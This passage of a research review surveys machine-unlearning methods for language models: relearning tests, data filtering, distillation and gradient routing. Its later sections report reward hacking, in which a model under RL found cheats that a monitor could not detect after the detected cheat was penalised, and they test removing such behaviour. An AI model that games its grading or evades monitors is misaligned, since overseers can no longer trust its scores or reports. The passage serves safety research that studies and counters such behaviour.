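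In the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, scored 0.515 on email addresses, compared with 0.915 for a simple method that Boglioni and colleagues restricted to the correct weights. Yet SimNPO made the model forget the addresses nearly as well. When the researchers trained the models further on other people's details, the model treated with the restricted method leaked the fewest forgotten email addresses. For phone numbers and driver's licenses, SimNPO resisted this training equally well. Changing the right weights can make forgetting more durable, but it isn't always necessary. The experiment gives each fact a fixed location, whereas an ordinary model may spread its knowledge much more widely.

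Several other papers treat location as only part of the problem. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) points out that the critical components can change as training updates the weights, so localization done beforehand can become outdated. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) uses evidence about location as one input when deciding which parameters to update and whether to change that choice later. Models also differ in how cleanly they separate kinds of knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and unlearning algorithms fixed and found that more disentangled models could forget the target with less damage to their other knowledge. Reliable localization would probably help, but current methods rarely provide it.

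### How quickly unlearned knowledge returns

Many unlearning methods train a finished model to do badly on examples of the unwanted knowledge, called the forget set, while keeping its performance on everything else. They do this without trying to locate the knowledge in the model. Some succeed almost perfectly, judged by the model's answers. In one test in *BLADE* (2026), the paper's method scored 0.01 for leaked knowledge, while seven others scored between 0.6 and 1.8. But the results of both this method and a strong rival got worse after a single pass of training on the forget set.

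*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports similar results for Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge about biology and cybersecurity. A modest amount of further training restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after unlearning with RMU, a widely used method that disrupts a model's internal activity on the data to be forgotten. It restored 30 points after unlearning with a variant of RMU.

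These tests are hard to interpret if the further training includes the removed facts, because it may teach them again. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret came back within one to three training steps after edits to various parts of a model. The unedited model took two steps to reach the same threshold, so the quick return is weak evidence that the secret survived the edits. The better evidence is that a probe could still read the secret perfectly from the edited model.

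*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes a test that avoids the ambiguity. Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that nobody could guess from the first set. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Since the retraining data didn't contain the tested facts, the weights must still have held them.

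Deeb and Roger also warn that tests may overestimate how durable a removal is when the model learned the target information in a separate fine-tuning phase rather than in its original training. Benchmarks built on fictional people often use such a phase.

Even harmless training can sometimes undo unlearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that forgotten content tends to return after training on separate, benign data, and attributes this mainly to syntax. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, by contrast, training on general background text did not bring the secret back. Relearning also depends on the unlearning method. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that adding its technique consistently reduced relearning when compared across models that had forgotten equally well.

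### Suppression or another route?

Degeneracy would explain why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly. Unlearning changes the parts that currently produce the answer, and makes few further changes once the answer disappears. A route that was inactive during unlearning may stay almost intact, and a little further training can bring it into use.

But a model with only one route can also recover unlearned facts that it wasn't retrained on. Suppose a model holds 100 facts in a single store, and one connection of strength *a* passes the requested fact to the output. Unlearning lowers *a* from 1 to 0, which blocks all 100 facts. Retraining on ten of them raises *a* again, and the other 90 return as well. If the model also had a second connection, *b*, which started at 0, retraining could raise *b* instead, and the 90 facts would return in the same way.

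A model may relearn knowledge after unlearning because the knowledge was only suppressed, or because the model switched to another route. Relearning speed alone can't distinguish these cases. A researcher would have to compare the components the model used before unlearning with those it uses after relearning. If they are the same, the original route has recovered.

The existing evidence supports suppression more directly, because probes can still detect the supposedly forgotten knowledge in the model's activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a similar argument that safety training may often add a suppressive "wrapper" to existing capabilities without removing them. The two explanations are compatible, though, since Guo and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that a model can keep the knowledge in one place and reach it by more than one route.

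### Filtering the training data

A model can't have a hidden mechanism for something it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. More than 90% of the documents passed a keyword filter. In one version, the researchers discarded every document the filter flagged. In another, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last 50 billion of the 550 billion training tokens and restored the harmless ones.

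The filtered models did poorly on a test of this knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text, over ten times as much as models with the best safeguards added after training did.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computation needed to train a model, but filtering the data for an existing model means training a replacement from scratch. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that this classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents only at a setting where more than half of what it flags is harmless. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool.

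Filtering training data works best for knowledge that comes from a recognizable set of documents. It works less well for behaviors like emergent misalignment, which seems to draw on characters from ordinary stories. A developer couldn't remove every villain from the data without losing a lot of useful text.

### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that a model can retain a capability even when its outputs no longer show it. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they later trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, so the two models had still differed internally despite their matching outputs.

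A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggests a practical method, which is to apply ordinary unlearning to a model and then train a fresh network to imitate it (distillation). The fresh network learns only from the outputs, which an inactive route barely affects. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods on Korean and on multiplication and division. Distillation slowed relearning every time, in some cases almost to the rate of a model trained on filtered data.

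Training a fresh network is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it:

θ_new = (1 − α) · θ_unlearned + α · β · N

Here θ is the model's weights, N is random noise and β sets the strength of the noise. When α is 0 the model is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the unlearning more durable but required more training to restore the model's other abilities. At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

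The results were weaker for Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with 2 billion parameters. The method made it harder to restore hazardous knowledge, but scores on a general knowledge test fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, using only 0.015% as much data as its original training. The fresh network can also learn any unwanted behavior that remains in the outputs of the model it copies.

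### Confining a behavior to known parameters

In 2024 Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed gradient routing, which lets a developer choose where a model will learn something instead of searching for it later. The developer reserves some parameters, labels examples of the unwanted material, and lets those examples update only the reserved parameters. After training, the developer deletes those parameters.

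Shilov and colleagues used a version of this to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden MLP units. Articles labeled as biology updated only these reserved parameters. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model needed 350 steps of further training to match an ordinary model on biology, as many as a model trained on strictly filtered data. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 50. Their method took about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

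The method doesn't need perfect labels. In a bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the parameters reserved for Spanish, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, about 0.7% of the unlabeled amount. They found that unlabeled Spanish mostly changed the reserved parameters, an effect called absorption, probably because these parameters had already specialized in Spanish.

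*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several removable modules in one model, so that a developer could give virologists access to virology knowledge and withhold it from others. One training run produced five versions of the model, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each. The results were close to those of filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

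Removing a module leaves some of the capability in place. In a test on children's stories, a model without the module for stories about deadlines did as well on those stories as an ordinary model 61% of the way through its training. A model never trained on those stories did as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through, because much of the same language appears in other stories.

While these experiments removed knowledge, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of cheating, with a monitor that detected only one. Penalizing the detected cheating stopped it, but the model cheated in another way on about 26% of attempts.

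They then left the reward unchanged and routed updates from flagged attempts only to a removable set of added units. They also trained the permanent part of the model separately on programming tasks that offered no way to cheat. After they deleted the removable units, cheating of every kind fell nearly to zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. Without this routing, the model still cheated on about 22% of attempts.

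The model already earned the reward through detectable cheating, and the undetected kinds never emerged during the routed training, so this isn't a clean test of removing several mechanisms. Better evidence comes from a much smaller model trained on simpler tasks. On some of these tasks, it used both detectable and undetectable cheats throughout training, and deletion suppressed both.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on records of programming work, half of which contained cheating, with only a fifth of the cheating examples labeled. Afterward the model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when instructed to. A model trained on records with all the cheating filtered out cheated on about 30% of the tasks, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. Filtering the new data couldn't remove an ability the model already had. But Ward and colleagues trained only one model with each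 method, and zero in 99 is compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 3%.

Whether undetected cheating disappears depends on what it shares with detected cheating. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail when what the removable part learns from detected cheating doesn't generalize to undetected cheating. A form of cheating with its own mechanism could then develop in the permanent part. Ward's team found only weak evidence of absorption, and in small exploratory tests they didn't see the clear separation of updates that Shilov and colleagues had reported. Deleting the removable part can also remove useful skills that formed there.

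*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes an attempt to move knowledge that a model already has. It uses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. Hazardous text updates only certain target experts, while general text trains the others with the target experts switched off. The method relies on the hazardous knowledge in the original experts losing its support and decaying. This is risky in a degenerate network, because an old route to that knowledge may survive if the model also uses parts of it for general text.

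### What a removal claim should show

Showing that a behavior has been removed takes more than a low score on the original test. It first requires testing the model on varied inputs, including formats and forms of the behavior that were not used in the removal. Guo and colleagues found large differences between edits only when they changed the format of the question. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, someone who looked only for the detectable kind of cheating would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

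Researchers who claim to have located a mechanism should also search the edited model again, because some backups become visible only after the main part is gone. They can then remove the candidates separately and together. They also need to compare the results with those from removing the same number of random parts, since enough damage will stop almost any behavior. If a method doesn't locate anything, researchers can still use probes to check whether the model represents the knowledge.

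Further training shows how durable the removal is, and the best comparison is a model that never learned the behavior. If both models learn it at the same rate, there is no sign that the removal left behind anything that helps relearning. Deeb and Roger retrain a model on some facts and test it on others, which separates recovery from new learning. Researchers also need to check general performance, since a badly damaged model may be slow to relearn the behavior only because it can no longer learn much.

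Measuring how much a model has changed internally cannot replace this test. Across 11 versions of Llama in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, those that had changed most on the target material tended to recover more of it (a correlation of 0.65), partly because versions that had barely changed had little to recover.

Whether a removal lasts also depends on how much further training the model gets. Roland and colleagues used about half a million tokens for each removed domain in their larger tests, while O'Brien and colleagues used up to 300 million. Roland's group notes that with much more data or computation, even a filtered model should partly recover what it lacks. Anyone who claims that a removal is durable therefore needs to say how much retraining the model withstood.

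Finally, researchers should repeat the procedure on models from separate training runs. Different runs can produce different circuits, so a location that works in one model may be wrong in another. Researchers should also repeat tests of methods that control training. When Ward and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the puzzles without any safeguard, two of three runs collapsed, and the model solved far fewer puzzles than before. They repeated their own method eight times on that task, so its success there is much more convincing than the single run with the larger model.
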